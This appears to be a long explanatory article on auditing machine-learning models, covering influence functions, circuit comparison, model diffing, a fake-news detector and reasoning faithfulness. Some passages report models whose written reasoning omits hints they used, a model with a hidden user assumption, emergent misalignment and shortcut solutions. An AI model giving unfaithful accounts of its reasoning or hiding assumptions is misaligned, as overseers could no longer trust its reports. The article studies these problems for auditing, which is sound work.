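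The researchers kept the seed fixed when they retrained, so high accuracy for one seed does not imply high accuracy for another. They would have to average over seeds to compare procedures. The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a predictable effect. Many standard training programs are not smooth. One remedy is to start the calculation after a few hundred training steps, but the result then leaves out anything the model learned during those steps.

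### What a real difference means

If two procedures give different influence scores, the difference exceeds the variation between seeds, and an accurate estimator confirms it, then changing certain training examples would have affected the two kinds of model differently. This helps an investigator decide which data to correct or which shortcut to test for, but it does not show what either model does when it receives an input.

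A model's parameters determine its computation, and different training data can lead to the same parameters. P has a weight of 2/3 after training on A, B and C, and would have the same weight after training on a single example with $x_1=3$ and a label of 2. The two versions would perform the same computation on every input, even though they depend on entirely different training examples.

Influence can also be close to zero for examples that a prediction depends on. K and Søgaard illustrate this with two neighbouring points that hold a classifier's boundary in place. Removing either one barely moves the boundary, because the other is still there, but removing both moves it a long way.

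Duplicate photographs have the same effect. Suppose that two copies of one photograph are the only training images with a certain stripe, and that the model has a separate weight $u$ for the stripe. Both copies have a label of 1. Training minimises half the squared error on each copy plus a small penalty, $0.05u^2$. With $m$ copies in the training set, the best weight is

$$u=\frac{m}{m+0.1}$$

When a test image's only relevant feature is the stripe, the model's output equals this weight. The output is 0.95 with both copies, 0.91 with one and 0 with neither. Removing one copy lowers it by only 0.04, and the influence formula gives an estimate of 0.02. The estimates for the two copies add up to 0.05, but removing both would lower the output by 0.95. Each copy has almost no influence alone, yet the model's prediction relies entirely on the stripe, which it learned from the pair.

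A datamodel would give a very different result, because its random halves of the training set often leave out both copies. Without a penalty on its weights, it would give each copy a weight of about 0.48. Both results are correct, because the two methods measure different effects.

The usual accuracy tests could easily miss this problem. When an experimenter removes a random 1% of the data, both copies disappear in about one draw in 10,000, so 300 draws have only about a 3% chance of including such a case. An estimator could therefore score almost perfectly and still be wrong about the pair. Removing both copies and retraining would expose the dependence, but the experimenter would first have to notice the duplicates.

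## Can the internal computations of two models be compared directly?

Yes, but the comparison depends on which internal changes the investigator chooses to make. It can show that two models respond differently to those changes, even if the unchanged models give identical outputs on every input. Showing that two models compute their answers the same way is much harder, because many different algorithms can fit the same network.

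### Counting the changes a mechanism allows

The hardest case is the lookup table and the rule that both add on a five-hour clock and give identical outputs. Small internal changes can move the table's outputs in 100 independent ways but the rule's in only 4. These counts depend on which internal changes each proposed mechanism permits, as specified by what Lžičař calls an implementation chart.

When a mechanism reuses the same stored numbers for several questions, a formula gives the count. Each of the 25 questions has five possible answers, which makes 125 combinations of a question and an answer. Put combinations in the same group if the mechanism forces their scores to change together, and group the questions in the same way. Then

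$$\text{independent changes}=\text{groups of combinations}-\text{groups of questions}$$

The subtraction is there because raising the scores of all five answers to a question by the same amount leaves their probabilities unchanged.

| Mechanism | Groups of combinations | Groups of questions | Independent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate entry for every question | 125 | 25 | 100 |
| One entry for both 2 plus 4 and 4 plus 2, and so on | 75 | 15 | 60 |
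| One rule for every question | 5 | 1 | 4 |

All three mechanisms can give exactly the same probabilities. Their counts differ from their numbers of parameters. Adding unused parameters, or splitting one parameter into two that the program adds together, leaves the count unchanged. The ordinary network that Lžičař trained on the five-hour clock has 5,189 parameters, but its count is 100. Lžičař found this count by calculating how each parameter affects the network's outputs and counting the independent effects. Networks with other random seeds gave the same count, and so did the untrained networks.

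The table and the rule would also respond differently to further training. If a programmer trains both on the answer to one question, such as 2 plus 4, only that question's entry in the table changes, while the rule's probabilities change equally for all 25 questions. An influence calculation, which estimates how each training example affects each answer, could therefore tell the two programs apart even though no test of their outputs can, provided the investigator knows which stored numbers training can change.

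A network that departs very slightly from a shared rule can have a much higher exact count than the rule itself, so Lžičař suggests checking how strongly each independent change affects the outputs. In a network for a seven-hour clock with a small departure from the rule, the sixth-strongest change had a strength of 0.15 and the seventh only 0.000014. This sharp drop comes after six changes, and six is the count for a shared rule on that clock.

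### Two programs with known algorithms

Lžičař also tested this approach on two transformers, the network design behind most language models. A compiler called Tracr had produced both from short programs, so their algorithms were known in advance. Their task was to mark every place in a sequence where the letter b comes directly after the letter a. One program checks the two letters in a single step. The other checks separately whether the previous letter is a and whether the current letter is b, then combines the results. The two transformers gave the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters.

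The compiler records where each transformer stores its intermediate results. Each result corresponds to a pair of directions, which are patterns of internal activity that the program can strengthen or weaken. Removing the pair for any one of four intermediate results changed the output at 17 of the 98 positions. Lžičař then tested whether the effects of small changes to a pair could predict the effect of that removal on sequences left out of the calculation.

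For the correct pair, the prediction error was practically zero. For other pairs the compiler named, it was at least 67% of the size of the effect. Even the best of 500 random pairs had errors between 1% and 6%.

When Lžičař changed the question slightly, the test no longer reliably identified the correct pair of directions. At the final output of each program, all 500 random pairs predicted the effect as well as the correct one. When the permitted changes included freely mixing the two directions, the test failed for three of the four intermediate results.

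It also relied on the compiler's record of where to look, which does not exist for an ordinary trained network. Lžičař concludes that the method can evaluate a proposed mechanism but cannot identify a unique mechanism from a model's predictions.

### One network with many explanations

Researchers who study the internals of trained networks often look for a circuit, the subset of components that produces a network's behaviour on a task, and then describe the algorithm it carries out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows why checking whether these descriptions match is not always a reliable way to compare two models.

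Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every possible circuit by running it on its own. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

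In another of their XOR networks, one circuit has several interpretations. In half of them, one neuron in the first layer computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and another computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. A neuron in the second layer receives both results.

| Inputs | NAND | NOR | Activity of the second-layer neuron | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | Medium | 0 |
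| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 0 | High | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | Low | 0 |

To interpret the second-layer neuron as a logic gate, an investigator has to decide which levels of activity count as 1. If medium and high both count, the neuron can be read equally well as copying NAND or as computing "NAND or NOR", because the two differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which never happens. On either reading, the output neuron has to get the answer to the whole problem from another neuron in the second layer. If only high counts, this neuron already gives the answer, and the output neuron can copy it. These interpretations describe different algorithms, but all of them fit the circuit's activity on every input.

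An investigator can rule out some interpretations by changing the neuron's activity and checking the output. Méloux and colleagues did this in a second search, which started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that might hold its intermediate results. To test a group, they ran the network on one input, replaced the group's activity with its activity on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms on the network with 85 circuits, but 159 ways of matching an algorithm to neurons passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

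The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. These totals overstate the number of distinct algorithms because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so networks with little spare capacity may be less ambiguous.

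Suppose an investigator describes network A as computing XOR as "OR and NAND", and network B as computing it as "the first input but not the second, or the second but not the first". The two networks may still work in the same way, because both descriptions might fit both networks. Finding the same description for both would not show that they work in the same way either, because each network might also fit descriptions that don't fit the other.

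A failed prediction is more informative than a successful one. If an algorithm predicts the result of every intervention on network A, but fails to do so for network B however it is matched to B's neurons, then the two networks differ. The investigator doesn't need a unique description of either network to conclude this, but must have searched B thoroughly for a match.

### Different circuits in language models

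A network may have several circuits for a task because several of its components can each do the task alone, just as either of the duplicate photographs in the earlier example was enough on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions to distinguish the possible explanations. When several still fit, it recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one.

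There is also a mathematical reason to expect many circuits in a large model. If a model's score for an answer is roughly a sum of contributions from many connections, different subsets of connections can add up to nearly the same total. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 contributions out of 20. If each contribution is between 0 and 1, every total is between 0 and 10, so an interval of 0.01 contains about 185 of these totals on average. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses this kind of argument to prove that, under mild assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce a model's behaviour on the same task.

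Experiments on language models have found such alternatives. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three models with roughly one to two billion parameters on questions that take two steps to answer. For example, a model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar" to a question about *The Lion King*. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and gave them the activity they had on the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of the 32 model-question pairs, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the correct one. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

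Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the model's preference. This was more common when the model was less confident in the correct answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results. Someone who found one of these subsets in one model and the other in a second model could easily conclude, wrongly, that the models worked differently.

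The choice of intervention can also create a misleading result. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. But replacing their activity with values recorded on other questions about capitals had almost no effect, because each neuron's activity was nearly the same for every question. The model relied on these neurons being active, but there was no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

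Two circuits can also look different but do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task in five language models from the Pythia family. After seeing a sequence such as A B C D, and later A B C, the model has to produce D. They extracted separate circuits for rare and common tokens (words or pieces of words), repeating each extraction three times, which gave them 75 circuits.

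Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections found for only one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions for the same kind of token also gave different circuits, so part of the difference came from the extraction method. The different connections therefore may not mean that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

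The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct interventions confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests correctly detected differences in the circuits' structure and function. The tests could still have missed very small differences on the copying task, or differences within a single component.

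*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that could not substitute for one another, so the result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does not mean that differences between circuits are always harmless. Someone comparing two models should therefore extract several circuits from each, as in the random-seed comparison described earlier, and test what the circuits do as well as how much they overlap.

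### Testing for a shared algorithm without describing it

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid the problem of multiple descriptions by comparing families of models. They count two descriptions of an algorithm as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To estimate whether two models share an algorithm, they

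1. find components in each model that have little effect on its behaviour on the task;
2. change or remove some of those components, which gives variants that should still use the same algorithm;
3. compare the internal activity of variants of the same model with that of variants of the other model.

Individual neurons in two networks have no natural correspondence, so the researchers measure how well a linear formula can convert one network's internal activity into the other's, and the reverse. If two models share an algorithm, a variant of the first should be as likely to resemble a variant of the second as to resemble another variant of the first. Let $q_1$ be the share of trials in which a variant of the first model is at least as close to another variant of that model as to a variant of the second, and let $q_2$ be the same share for the second model. The congruity score is

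$$1-|q_1+q_2-1|$$

If both shares are 50%, the score is 1. If variants of the same model are always closer, both shares are 100% and the score is 0. At 90% each, it is 0.2. But the score is also 1 if one share is 100% and the other is 0%, which could happen if the variants of one model were almost identical and those of the other were spread widely around them. Checking the two shares separately distinguishes this case from one where both are 50%.

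Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then run a check, such as whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for repeated numbers without sorting. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts match. For example, it turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 0, 1, which has no matching counts, and 1, 2, 2 into 0, 1, 1, where the last two match.

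The researchers built a transformer for each algorithm, then trained 100 variants of each with different sizes and parameters. All 600 models had an accuracy above 96%, so accuracy alone would barely have distinguished them. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity scores. The average score was 0.43 among sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting algorithms and the other two. The 0.43 average seems to include each sorting algorithm's score with itself. If those scores were close to 1, different sorting algorithms scored only about 0.24 with each other.

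This is good evidence that the method can detect when models of similar accuracy use different algorithms. But the researchers trained the variants to respond to internal changes in the same way as the original transformer. Ordinary training doesn't require this, so two models trained the ordinary way might have less similar internal activity even if they use the same algorithm.

Sun and Toneva next applied the method to existing language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that models within each family use similar circuits for this task, but the two families use different ones. To make ten variants of each model, Sun and Toneva changed the outputs of attention heads (components that move information between words)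 outside the known circuit. They replaced these outputs with the ones the same heads produced on a sentence where the names were swapped.

The average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Pythia models of very different sizes scored highly, which could allow researchers to study a small model in place of a large one. The results agree with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their internal activity less similar even if both used the same algorithm. Two pairs of models from different families had unusually high scores, which the researchers could not fully explain.

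A congruity score is hard to interpret without a comparison from the same experiment. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech, the score was 0.48, slightly above the average for the sorting algorithms. The score also depends on which components the investigator changes to make the variants, just as Lžičař's count depends on which changes the implementation chart permits. The method also does not produce a description of either algorithm, although it does not require one.

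Under certain assumptions, similar internal activity provably limits how different two models' algorithms can be. The limit is weak when models with very different internals can carry out the same algorithm, so a high similarity score then leaves more room for the algorithms to differ.

### Model diffing

Researchers often want to know how two language models differ without having a particular algorithm or task in mind. Model diffing is an automated search for such differences. It is separate from ModelDiff, which compares how training procedures depend on their data.

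Some methods compare the models' internal activity. A crosscoder, for example, learns to describe the activity of both models with a common set of features, such as one that is active in text about medicine. A feature that is active in only one model may point to a difference in behaviour, but standard crosscoders tend to find features that both models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a modified version that is better at finding features exclusive to one model, even when the models have different designs.

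Other methods use only the models' outputs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two of these in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. In the simpler method, a language model reads pairs of responses to the same prompts, lists the differences, and summarises those that recur. The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can interpret. The autoencoder is applied to a third model as it reads the responses, not to the models being compared, and the method looks for features that are more common when the third model reads one model's responses than the other's.

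The researchers collected responses to 1,000 real user prompts and tested the proposed differences on another 500. The two methods were about equally good at predicting which model would show a given behaviour, but the simpler method usually described differences in more general terms. For example, a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of responses, up from 0.7%. The simpler method described this change as organising information in tables, while the autoencoder method described it as using more of the vertical bars and hyphens that form them.

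This result shows that a simple method can compete with a more complicated one when both use outputs, but not that comparing outputs works as well as comparing internals. In another test, Kempf and colleagues used a model trained to assume its user was a woman. Both methods found that its responses were shorter and less detailed than the original model's, but neither found the assumption, which the model never stated in the responses they studied. They suggest that a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it, but they did not test one.

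## What should a developer or auditor do with a model that tests well?

A developer can rely on a good held-out score if the model will keep receiving the same kind of input and only its answers matter. If the inputs may change, or if people will need reasons for the answers, the developer also has to find out what the model depends on. The easiest way is to test the model on edited inputs or on data from another source. Tracing its errors to training examples or studying its internals requires more access and work.

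### When a hidden difference matters

Suppose a factory uses a classifier to sort photographs of two kinds of bolt. The camera, the lamp and the bolts stay the same, and the held-out test is a random sample of recent photographs. A classifier that gets 99.9% of the sample right will sort about 99.9% of next week's bolts correctly, whether it depends on the thread or on a reflection that only one kind of bolt produces. The factory has little reason to find out which, though it should keep checking a few photographs a week in case the lamp changes. If it also uses the classifier at a second site with a different lamp, the old score no longer applies there.

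How a model reaches its answers also matters when the people affected can ask for an explanation. Two models might reject the same loan application, one because of the applicant's debts and the other because of the applicant's postcode. Paying off the debts would change only the first model's answer, so the bank can't give the applicant useful advice or an honest reason without knowing which factor its model uses.

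A developer with several equally accurate models has to choose one. Among the sentence models that D'Amour and colleagues trained, some relied on occupational stereotypes far more than others, and choosing one that relied on them less would have sacrificed almost no accuracy. A recent audit of fake-news detectors shows that the highest-scoring model can be the wrong choice.

### A fake-news detector with a near-perfect score

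Many researchers have trained fake-news detectors on a public collection of 21,417 genuine and 23,481 fake articles, and the detectors routinely score above 98%. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined what those scores mean. All the genuine articles came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the publisher, without detecting whether a story is true.

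The collection made this very easy. Each article has a subject label, and no label occurs in both classes, so a classifier given only the label got every test article right. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of genuine articles and 0.04% of fake ones. With an ordinary random split, 19% of test articles also appeared word for word in the training data.

After Verma removed the labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, a simple classifier's F1 score fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. (F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the classifier flags.) Training on 543 articles gave 93%, and so did deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights. The remaining differences were spread across the style of writing. Words such as "said" and the days of the week pointed to a genuine article, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to a fake one.

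For the main comparison, Verma trained two detectors on the cleaned articles. One was a linear classifier that uses weighted counts of words and word pairs. The other was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with about 66 million parameters. Verma tested both on a random fifth of the articles, on articles with subject labels absent from the training data, and on articles published later than the training data.

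| Test | Average precision, word counts | Average precision, DistilBERT | F1, word counts | F1, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random articles | 99.95% | 100.00% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| New subjects | 94.75% | 87.11% | 80.7% | 25.9% |
| Later articles | 99.64% | 99.99% | 97.7% | 99.2% |

DistilBERT did slightly better than the word-count model on the random test. On new subjects, it lost 12.9 points of average precision, while the word-count model lost 5.2. DistilBERT's F1 score fell sharply because it labelled nearly everything as fake, including about 77% of the genuine articles. A better cut-off would have raised that score to 80%, still below the 89% that the word-count model could have reached. In all five runs with different seeds, DistilBERT's average precision on new subjects was below the word-count model's.

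The usual development process would not have revealed the problem. Verma chose between saved versions of DistilBERT using held-out articles on the training subjects, where its F1 score was 99.95%. Testing on later articles, which developers often recommend as a more realistic check, hardly lowered the scores.

Average precision fell partly because fake articles made up 46% of the random test but only 12% of the new-subject test. Average precision tends to fall when the target class is rarer. Both detectors were tested on the same mix, so they can still be compared. The chance that a random fake article ranks above a random genuine one does not depend on the mix, and it fell by 1.2 points for the word-count model and 3.5 points for DistilBERT.

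Verma argues that DistilBERT relied more heavily on the publisher's style, so its performance fell more when that style stopped predicting the label. The new-subject test supports only part of this explanation. The genuine articles in the test still came from Reuters, so a detector that relied only on the agency's general style should have kept working. DistilBERT had probably learned something narrower, such as how Reuters covers American politics, the subject of all the genuine articles in its training data. Verma acknowledges that the test changes the topic, the section and the time of collection together.

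A harder test used LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. The word-count model ranked a false statement above a true one 56% of the time and DistilBERT 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Both were less accurate than a program that calls every statement true. The statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so the change in length may explain some of the failure.

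### Right answers from invalid methods

When a language model solves science problems, an auditor can read its solutions as well as check its answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied solutions that reach the correct answer by guessing, searching or recalling a formula at the step the problem was meant to test. The shortcut here is a step in the solution rather than a feature of the input.

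In one of the researchers' examples, a model had to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until a product matched. The researchers count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory. A number has only one set of prime factors, so a match proves that the answer is right. The shortcut is therefore no problem for someone who only needs the six primes, but it matters to anyone using the score to judge the model's grasp of number theory.

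To measure how common such shortcuts are, Ren and colleagues asked experts with PhDs in mathematics, physics and chemistry to label 300 solutions. Each solution was labelled by one expert, who did not know whether an automatic check had flagged it. The experts found shortcuts in 35% of the solutions, but the researchers had deliberately included many suspicious ones, so 35% is not an estimate of the usual rate.

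The researchers then used the labels to build a panel of three language models that vote on whether a solution contains a shortcut. The panel agreed with the experts 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered sound. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very difficult questions.

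Eleven models produced 3,528 solutions for the two harder groups. For every model, the panel flagged some answers that the usual scoring counts as correct. GPT-4.1 had the largest share of its correct answers flagged, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest, at 8.2%. Leaving out the flagged answers changes the order of the five most accurate models.

| Model | Correct answers | Rank | Correct with no flagged shortcut | Rank |
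|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 1 | 38.0% | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 2 | 41.7% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 3 | 34.8% | 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 4 | 37.5% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 5 | 40.4% | 2 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max are the closest to a tie in accuracy, but the panel flagged 24% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 18% of Qwen's.

I would not put much weight on the exact order. Each model solved only about 320 problems, so the gap in accuracy between GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 is about four answers. Gemini's rise may also be partly due to the voting rule. Gemini is one of the three judges and does not judge its own solutions, so both other judges must agree to flag one, while two votes out of three are enough for a model outside the panel.

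In the labelled set, the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged sound solutions, so Ren and colleagues treat their reported rates as lower bounds. But the panel flagged only 12.3% of Kimi-K3's solutions, a lower rate than the 17% of sound solutions it wrongly flagged in the labelled set. Its error rates must therefore vary between groups of solutions, and the true rate for a particular model could be lower than the reported one.

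In another experiment, the researchers told three models to avoid shortcuts and to give up when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Of the 8.2 points lost, 4.8 were answers with flagged shortcuts, which the models had not properly derived. The other 3.4 were answers without flagged shortcuts, so the instructions also removed some sound solutions.

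### Why a model's written reasoning does not settle the matter

The panel could judge only what the models wrote. If a model reached an answer in some other way and then wrote out a valid derivation, the panel would find nothing wrong.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case in which a model's written reasoning did not match its computation. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity into features and traced how those features affected one another as the model added 36 and 59. One path produced a rough estimate of the sum while another determined the last digit, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the usual school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

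Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum in one go. The explanation it gives is a correct way to add 36 and 59, so neither the explanation nor the answer shows that the model used a different method.

The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Steps that a model writes before answering may well affect the result, because the model processes them as it continues, but they can still leave out something important. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments in which researchers added a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

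An auditor who can see only the model's outputs can add a hint to the prompt, then check whether the answer changes and whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. The auditor can also delete or alter one written step. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on that step. If the answer changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the altered text may be unlike anything the model would write. Neither test would have exposed the mismatch for 36 + 59, which could be found only by examining the model's internal computation.

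Researchers often skip these checks. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning and found that 21.7% relied on such reasoning as an account of the model's internal computation, either in their main method or in a safety argument. Among 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

The paper still recommends using the model's written reasoning for communication and monitoring, and notes that hint tests may overstate the problem. On hard problems, a model may need the written steps to reach the answer, which makes them more likely to reflect its computation. Internal inspection also has gaps. Anthropic reports that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that understanding the result takes a few hours of human work for a prompt of tens of words.

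### Four children and 415 mislabelled emails

Once an auditor has found a wrong answer, estimating how much each training example influenced it can help find its source in the training data. Koh and Liang demonstrated this on a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They used logistic regression with 127 features, such as age, length of stay and test results, and data on about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals.

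The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital. The researchers deliberately created a fault by removing 20 children who had not returned. Three of the remaining four had returned, and the new model misclassified many of the children in the test set. Because children were such a small share of the patients, average accuracy could easily hide these errors.

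Inspecting the model's coefficients, a common way to look for such a fault, failed here because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one that marks a patient as a child. The size of a coefficient does not show how many patients it is based on.

Koh and Liang then picked a random child the model had misclassified and calculated how much each training patient influenced that prediction. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned to hospital made the prediction worse, while the fourth, who had not returned, made it better. Koh and Liang also calculated how changing the four children's features would affect the prediction, and found that much of the influence came from the feature that marks a patient as a child.

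The estimates may well be too small, since four patients supply nearly all the information about that feature, just as A supplied most of the curvature for model P. They still put the right patients at the top. But the method needed a wrong prediction to start from, so an auditor who never checked the model on children would have had nothing to trace.

The second case needs no test example at all. Koh and Liang trained a spam filter on 4,147 emails after switching the labels of a random 10%, or about 415. They then simulated a person who checks emails one by one and corrects any wrong labels. To decide which to check first, they estimated how much the loss on each training email would rise if that email were removed from training. In the notation used earlier, this is the email's influence on itself with the sign reversed:

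$$\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A high value means the model fits the email's label largely because that email is in the training data. Other emails provide little support for the label, as you would expect if it were wrong.

Over 40 repetitions with different labels switched, checking emails in this order found the switched labels faster than checking the highest-loss emails first, and much faster than checking at random. Loss alone is a weaker guide because a model can fit a mislabelled email quite well if the email contains unusual words. The inverse Hessian accounts for this by giving more weight to emails that differ from the rest. Real labelling errors may be harder to find than these random ones. If everyone who labels the data makes the same mistake, the wrong labels reinforce one another, much like the duplicate photographs described earlier.

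### Concept Influence

Developers of language models usually want to explain a general tendency, such as flattery or harmful advice, but measuring influence on a single response often picks out training texts that share its vocabulary. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test loss in the influence formula with a measure of the tendency.

They start with a direction $v$, a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when the model's text shows the trait. If $a(x)$ is the activity in one layer for a test input $x$, then $v^{\top}a(x)$ measures how strongly the trait is present. With the sign convention used earlier, the influence of a training example $z$ on the trait is

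$$-\,\nabla\big(v^{\top}a(x)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive value means that giving $z$ more weight would strengthen the trait.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on four data sets. Half of each set was harmless and the other half contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty maths solutions. Another language model then rated the trained models' responses for malice and flattery.

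To check the rankings, the researchers removed the most influential examples and trained again. On all four data sets, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced the unwanted trait more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. They also trained on only the most influential examples. For the insecure code, the malice score was about 1 out of 100 with the full set and roughly ten times as high with the selected examples, so part of the data was much more harmful than the full set's score suggested.

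Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, almost the same as for ordinary influence, not counting the time to approximate the inverse Hessian. A much simpler method that only measures how strongly each training text activates the direction $v$ took 57 seconds. It was competitive when the harmful texts resembled the trait, but could fail completely on the faulty maths solutions, probably because a wrong calculation does not look malicious.

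The simple method did best on real data, a set of conversations between people and assistants in which 2% to 3% of the texts are toxic. Training on all the conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the simple method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. Since the simple method can be either the best or useless, a developer should check its choices by retraining. All of these methods need someone to name the trait in advance.

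### A working order

It makes sense to begin with the tests that need the least access, and go on only if a question remains.

| Step | Access needed | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit inputs, or use data from a new source | The model's answers and a way to label the new inputs | Shows whether a suspected feature changes the answer |
| 2. Feature attribution | Usually the parameters | Suggests features that nobody had suspected |
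| 3. Influence, with a same-procedure control | Parameters, training data and the training program | Suggests which examples led to the dependence |
| 4. Retraining without the suspect data | Training data, the training program and computing time for several runs | Shows whether removing those examples corrects the fault |
| 5. Internal comparison | Parameters and internal activity, plus specialist time | May find differences that the outputs do not reveal |

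Before any of this, anyone with the data can run Verma's quickest checks by counting the duplicates, training one model on the labels and dates without the text, and training another on 1% or 2% of the examples. If either model scores near the maximum, the test is probably too easy to support strong conclusions. All of Verma's word-count experiments took about twelve minutes on one processor.

For the fake-news detector, step 1 could involve rewriting a genuine article in the style of a website while keeping its facts, and a fake one in the style of a news agency. If the auditor can list the processes that might explain the answers, they can use a method such as Interventional Separation Selection to choose the edits. If nobody knows what to edit, feature attribution can help find a candidate, as it did with the watermark on the horse photographs. The auditor then goes back to step 1 and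 edits that feature, because a heat map alone doesn't confirm that the model relies on it.

Many audits can stop at testing the model's answers. A buyer who wants to know whether a detector will work on a new publisher's articles needs a few hundred labelled articles from that publisher, not an explanation of the detector's parameters. An outside auditor may have to stop there, since companies often provide only their models' answers. The audit report should then list the edits the auditor tried, because a good result applies only to those.

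Steps 3 and 4 are mainly for developers, who can change the training data. If they are comparing two training procedures, the influence lists must differ more between procedures than between seeds of the same procedure before the difference can be attributed to the procedures. Retraining comes next because influence scores poorly predict the results of retraining in many deep networks. Developers should train several models with the suspect examples and several without, then repeat the edits from step 1 on both groups, since the held-out score alone could miss the fault again.

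Removing examples may not be enough. If every true article in a collection comes from one publisher, no subset of that collection can separate truth from that publisher's style. Verma suggests collecting both true and false articles from the same publisher, for example by including articles it later corrected or retracted.

Internal comparison comes last because it is slow and its results depend on which changes the investigator makes. It is worth the effort when the property being checked may never appear in the outputs, as with the model whose outputs never stated its assumption that the user was a woman.

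### Models with a fixed set of concepts

An alternative is to build a model whose explanations are part of its design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe one called Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Just before its output, the model passes its internal activity through a layer of concepts, such as a topic or a style of writing. The score for each possible next token $y$ is then an exact sum:

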